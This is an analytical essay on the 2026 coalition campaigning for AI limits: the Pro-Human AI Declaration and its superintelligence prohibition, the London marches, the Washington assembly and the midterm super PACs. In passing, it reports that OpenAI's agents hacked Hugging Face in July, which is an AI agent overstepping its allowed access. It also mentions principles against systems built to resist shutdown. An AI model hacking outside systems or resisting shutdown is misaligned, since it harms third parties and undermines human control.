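The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Guests learned who else was attending only when they walked into the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that union representatives sat next to church leaders and conservative academics, and that progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met commentators from Donald Trump's movement. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had tried out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan.

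The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, said that corporate interests had come to dominate other events she attended. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed its 23 principles for AI research.

At least 94% of attendees approved each position in the declaration. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly people agreed that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to it. But the approval figure covers only positions that made it into the text. The group may have left out proposals that divided it, and there is no public record of what those were.

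Organized labor had a small part in the meeting. The Future of Life Institute posted biographies of people from AI safety groups and from groups focused on children, religion, privacy and corporate power. Only one came from a labor federation's organization, and none came from an artists' union. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the declaration after months of conversations with Tegmark. She told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it."

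The institute chose the guests and wrote the preamble, so the declaration is better evidence about a coalition led by a safety group than about one between equals. In 2023 the Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA were on strike with their own demands already written, and they might have insisted on doing more of the drafting.

### Who signed the declaration

The institute released the declaration on March 4. The signatories included the teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, which carried a report by the news agency AFP. Other signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

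The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. The institute had initially listed it, but The Verge later corrected Nguyen's article to say that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, had signed. The federation has construction unions to satisfy, so its signature would have suggested that they accepted the declaration too.

By November, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. Although the industry had been kept out of the meeting, the signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division. As with the 2023 extinction statement, the signature of someone who builds advanced AI could mean that he accepts real limits or that he does not expect the text to constrain him.

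Weingarten's union could have campaigned for child safety alone, but she joined because she thought lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some of her political opponents were asking for the same thing. An AI safety group could have reasoned the same way about unions in 2023.

### Eight principles on catastrophe and two on work

News reports differ on whether the declaration has 33 principles or 34. The published text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33. The institute's page for the meeting lists a principle on honesty about AI capabilities twice, which may explain the higher figure.

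The table sorts the 33 by subject. It counts a principle as being about catastrophe even if it also has other purposes.

| Subject | Number | What the principles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 8 | Two general principles on human control; a prohibition on superintelligence; off-switches; dangerous designs; review of highly autonomous systems; irreversible loss of human agency; criminal penalties for executives, including for catastrophic harm |
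| Work and income | 2 | Broad sharing of the prosperity AI creates; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society |
| Creative work and copyright | 0 | None |
| Other subjects | 23 | Children, relationships, privacy, monopolies, liability, labelling and others |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Labels on AI-generated content would help illustrators, for example, and a right to delete personal data from training sets might help an actor whose voice a company had copied. But a more generous count would not change the main result. No principle limits the replacement of staff or requires a company to get permission or pay before training on someone's work, so the declaration contains no job-protection demand as defined here.

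The signatories asked for almost nothing on work or creativity, which is surprising because the declaration's preamble is largely about replacement. It warns of a race in which AI replaces people "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled the gap by publishing a supplemental statement on the same day. The statement called work "an essential element of human dignity" and listed eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, support for copyright and a role for workers in AI research. This let the institute join the declaration without making the other signatories negotiate over labor law. Unions and safety groups could have done the same in 2023, with a short shared text and a separate list for each partner. Separate lists would have protected the wording of each partner's demands,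 but they would also have made it easy for a politician to grant one list and ignore the others.

The supplement also contained a mild version of a common criticism from the left, that people who warn about superintelligence exaggerate what AI can do. The Tech Institute wanted people to "recognize the limitations" of the technology and to reject the idea that its adoption was inevitable. The second aim suits a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, but stressing AI's limitations does not, because the prohibition is urgent only if AI may soon overcome them.

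### What happened to the demand on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had already called for a prohibition in October 2025, in a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. AI scientists, artists, religious leaders and conservatives such as Bannon signed it, but that was its only demand. Comparing this statement with the declaration is probably the best available test of whether a joint platform weakened the wording.

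| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until most scientists agree that it "will be done" safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it | Until most scientists agree that it "can be done" safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it |
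| Who would act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories did not | Not specified | Not specified |
| What else the text asked for | Shared safety protocols, audits and other regulation | Nothing | 32 other principles |

The joint platform kept the 2025 statement's demand almost unchanged. The only change to its conditions was from "will be done" safely to "can be done" safely. The new wording is slightly weaker, since scientists might agree that somebody could build superintelligence safely while doubting that a particular company would. The change may just have been an editing choice, and nothing suggests that a union asked for it.

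The declaration's prohibition is stronger than the six-month pause proposed in 2023 because it has no end date and could be lifted only with both scientific agreement and public support, but it is less precise about when it starts. The pause would have applied immediately to any laboratory training a model beyond GPT-4. Under the declaration, a company could build a far more capable model and claim that it was not superintelligence, because the text neither defines superintelligence nor sets a threshold for it.

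That change came before the joint platform, so the platform did not cause it. As Leicht argued, the GPT-4 threshold was already useless because companies had long since passed it. The declaration partly makes up for the lost threshold. One principle requires independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and another rules out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These principles could cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, while most workplace rules would not.

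The declaration did drop the most frightening reason for the demand, human extinction. The introduction to the 2025 statement listed extinction among the concerns about superintelligence. The declaration mentions weapons of mass destruction and "catastrophic harm" but does not use the word "extinction". Some people in the safety community had feared this kind of self-censorship. The allies may have made it necessary, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that they did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. But message research had also found that extinction was an unpopular argument, so the institute might have dropped the word even without allies.

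The signatories' commitment was also fairly loose. They agreed with "the spirit" of the principles, which leaves each free to reject a particular one. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement affirmed the five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge", but did not mention that heading's prohibition on superintelligence.

### Less attention for the central demand

Neither AFP's report on the launch nor Nguyen's article mentioned the declaration's prohibition on superintelligence. AFP gave three examples of specific measures in the declaration: a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives. Nguyen's examples of what the participants agreed on were autonomous weapons, children and legal personhood. AFP did quote Tegmark saying that superintelligence could by definition "replace every human job."

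Two articles are a small sample, but they fit the expectation that a demand gets less attention when it is one of 33. Coverage of the 2023 pause letter could hardly have left out the pause. The demand therefore seems to have been weakened more by reduced attention than by changes to its wording.

The release coincided with an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which the institute had launched earlier that month. According to AFP, the campaign targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where the institute said AI was already affecting the economy.

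There was little need to hide the superintelligence demand from voters. In a March poll of 1,004 likely voters that the institute published, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until somebody proved it safe, close to the 73% who wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and the 72% who thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. The institute had an interest in the result, and the 2023 surveys showed that people easily agree with statements in polls. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the superintelligence clause reduced support for the rest of the declaration.

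### The coalition march in February

Campaigners in London tried a looser arrangement on February 28, 2026, when PauseAI and several smaller groups marched with Pull the Plug, a new group focused mainly on AI's present harms. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up Pull the Plug.

The two main organizers kept their demands separate. PauseAI wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and decide how companies should develop AI. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, set up a separate sign-up page so his group could keep its message focused on the risks of future AI. The page, PauseAI's *March Against the Machines*, presented the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

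Transformer reported an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI UK's review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives a figure of around 300 and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant's account, claims "thousands", far more than either organizer claimed.

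If that is right, PauseAI brought about 150 people, compared with only a few dozen at its protest the previous summer. PauseAI's own turnout therefore grew, rather than the same supporters simply joining a larger crowd. Some may have come because a bigger event seemed more worthwhile, but PauseAI had also had eight more months to recruit.

Speakers and marchers spent less of the day on extinction than they would have at a PauseAI event. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but a lecturer who had won a legal case against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers talked about data centers and water. Picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". According to Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global chief executive, the speakers all concluded that AI development should slow down.

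A movement can still gain from having a smaller share of a much larger event. PauseAI UK reported that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* all covered the march. The group considered the march a great success in bringing together the AI ethics and AI safety camps, which had distrusted each other in 2023. PauseAI had an obvious reason to say so, but it had not given up any of its own wording to bring the camps together.

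### Misgivings in the safety community

Before the march, Miller wrote that most people in AI safety supported broad protests in theory but had misgivings when that meant working with groups that did not emphasize existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organizers sincere and easy to work with. Some people who replied to him disputed that most people in AI safety supported broad protests even in theory.

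One person worried about alliances whose members seem to agree only because they use the same words for different things. Another thought the movement's main problem was still getting people to understand superintelligence. In this person's view, even employees of AI companies tended to picture it as a more competent chatbot, and talking about present harms would usually add to the confusion. The second person would have felt differently if the movement had good policies that were already politically feasible and needed only a bigger coalition. But they thought the policies that would help were radical, such as a treaty with China to pause frontier development, and that politicians would accept them only once they understood the danger.

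This argument is stronger than a general fear of losing focus because it separates winning votes for a demand from explaining it. Allies can add votes when legislators already understand the demand, as unions and actors did for SB 1047, but they help less when legislators do not yet see why anyone would make it. The safety movement was closer to needing that explanation in 2023, when few people had thought about superintelligence. However, the argument assumes that allies displace the explanation, and in February PauseAI's leaders gave theirs to a crowd several times larger than their previous one.

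A separate worry was Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies, which one critic thought would probably be a disaster because much of the public had been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Someone replied that assembly members are paid to study the subject and hear from experts, and that this seems to work fairly well. An assembly might endorse or reject a pause, so a safety campaigner who supported the demand would have been taking a risk. Keeping the demands separate let PauseAI avoid that risk.

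### The extinction march in November

On November 21, PauseAI UK organized a march about extinction alone. The group had promised the largest demonstration for AI safety in the world "by a substantial margin". Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that hundreds of people walked from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. The news reports gave no exact count, so we can't tell whether the march was larger than February's.

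The message was much more uniform. Placards read "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as a human) and "AI is an extinction threat". Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three marchers, all of whom talked about the end of humanity or the loss of control over AI. One, a 33-year-old called Chris, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems. He thought cybersecurity was important too, but described it as a separate problem.

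The two marches are useful to compare because PauseAI UK helped organize both, in the same city and year. They suggest that a march about extinction alone could draw a crowd roughly comparable in size to the coalition's. If PauseAI supplied only half of the marchers in February, it had probably increased its own turnout by November.

But in between, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and a researcher left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A march about extinction might have been much smaller in February. PauseAI may also have kept some of the people who first heard of it through the coalition march.

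Pull the Plug had meanwhile become more confrontational. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report from the autumn, describes the group's activists disrupting a technology industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Other AI campaigns have rejected such direct action. Because PauseAI had kept its name and demands distinct, it could more easily avoid blame for its former partner's tactics than if the two had shared a platform.

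### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought its American coalition together again on September 15, at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people attended, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report carried by WVIA. Sanders spoke first, and Bannon followed. The attendees included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The report does not mention a union leader among them.

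Catastrophic risk was more prominent here than in reports of the declaration's launch. Sanders talked about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping human control. He promised to introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, and hoped that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI.

A permanent ban is stronger than the declaration's prohibition, which could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. It is also stronger than Sanders' own data-center bill of March, whose binding provisions contained no ban. Sanders is one of labor's closest allies in Congress and held a press conference with union leaders in April. His demands on superintelligence became more ambitious over the year, while people who feared dilution would have expected them to weaken.

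Bannon agreed with Sanders about the power of technology companies but disagreed on policy. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. He also wanted AI laboratories to remove Chinese nationals. These measures would have made it harder to negotiate the treaty Sanders wanted, and without some agreement, critics can object that an American pause would let China overtake the United States.

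The main disagreement on stage was therefore about China, not about safety versus jobs, and it would have divided a coalition even without unions or artists. The declaration avoids the issue because its principles do not mention China or say whether countries should act together, but a bill or a treaty cannot avoid it for long.

The coalition still faced old accusations despite its breadth. AFP reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had dismissed the institute's efforts as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. The day before the assembly, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but thought companies, rather than Congress, should be responsible for safety. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers", which suggests he thought the label was damaging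 enough to reject even in front of people who might have accepted it.

### Demands on candidates in the midterm elections

The Future of Life Institute could not endorse candidates because it is a charity, but other groups took up that work. One was the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It started in June 2026 with support from technology workers and labor unions, according to Blavity. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes a "big tent" of parents, AI safety researchers, progressives and union members worried about their jobs.

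The Guardrails Alliance was a narrower coalition than the declaration's because it had no obvious place for conservatives. Shaunna Thomas, one of its leaders, described its aim as stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. Republicans who had signed the declaration alongside Bannon would have had trouble supporting that. The Guardrails Alliance shows how an alliance with labor could have tied AI safety to one party even without changing any of the movement's demands.

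In October the Guardrails Alliance super PAC announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates the AI industry supported, two Republicans and a Democrat facing a democratic socialist. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised more than $140 million. The $1.2 million was only the alliance's first advertising purchase for the general election, but it illustrates how little union support had done to close the financial gap.

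Industry money seems to have affected what candidates were willing to say. Common Dreams (2026) cites a Politico report from September that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation because it might provoke heavy spending against them. A safety movement with more allies could have offered those candidates volunteers and endorsements, but it could not have matched the industry's advertising.

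Guardrails Action, which appears to be the super PAC's sister organization, threatened politicians instead. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that the group's October letter warned them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

After the November elections, more than 50 groups wrote to the Democratic leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, about who should lead the committees that would handle AI. According to Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, the organizers included Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress. They wanted committee leaders who would:

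- support binding rules to protect workers, consumers and children from the risks of advanced AI
- oppose federal laws that would override stronger state laws
- refuse money from industry super PACs.

None of these conditions mentions superintelligence, a pause or a limit on training. A committee chair could meet all three by passing a law on chatbots and workplace surveillance. The conditions would still help the safety movement by protecting state laws such as SB 53 and keeping some of the industry's allies out of important positions. But they are much less specific than the declaration that many campaigners had supported eight months earlier.

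Unions and artists probably did not cause the softening. The groups leading the effort worked mainly on technology policy, and they were writing about committee appointments rather than a bill. They needed conditions that many Democrats could accept. Supporters of the nuclear freeze also softened their demand as they sought votes in Congress.

Bolden reports an estimate that AI came up in 40% of congressional races, and the groups claimed that voters had shown enthusiasm for stronger rules. The election may have improved the groups' chances of getting a law, but they were still asking party leaders in the letter to choose people who might write one.

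### Whether the allies or the incidents produced the gains

The safety movement had far more public support in the autumn of 2026 than at the start of the year. Its new allies were probably not the main reason, because the growth followed alarming news about AI very closely.

PauseAI's figures give the clearest evidence. Formosa Deportiva reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A rise from about 50 a week to 681 in around two months is hard to attribute to a declaration from March. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week may account for some of the sign-ups, but Coxon's warning gave people a reason to look for a protest.

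The news also helped the other side of the coalition. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender and one of the activists at the Nvidia dinner, had joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. Her worry about catastrophe led her to a group that had begun with a focus on present harms.

People inside the industry also did things that unions and artists could not have done. Employees of AI laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," in July, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September. Their views carried weight because they were building the technology. The safety movement's long-standing ties to the laboratories were probably more useful here than its alliance with labor. This supports the critics who told Ellen in 2023 not to alienate sympathetic people inside the companies.

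The allies still deserve some of the credit. NPR cited public concern about data centers, along with warnings from insiders, among the reasons for the executives' change of position, and local campaigners had been building opposition to data centers for well over a year. The Guardrails Alliance, which unions helped support, had also played an important part in organizing technology workers. Pressure from those workers preceded OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to withdraw $25 million from Leading the Future, about 20 times what the Guardrails Alliance was spending on its October advertisements.

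Before the summer's incidents became known, the coalition had also written a demand to prohibit superintelligence in terms that unions and conservatives would sign, and had organized what was then Britain's largest protest about AI. The incidents cannot explain the wording of a declaration published four months before the first of them. But they make it hard to use the Assembly or the November march to estimate how many people a coalition would have attracted in 2023, when campaigners were asking the public to fear something that had not yet begun to happen.
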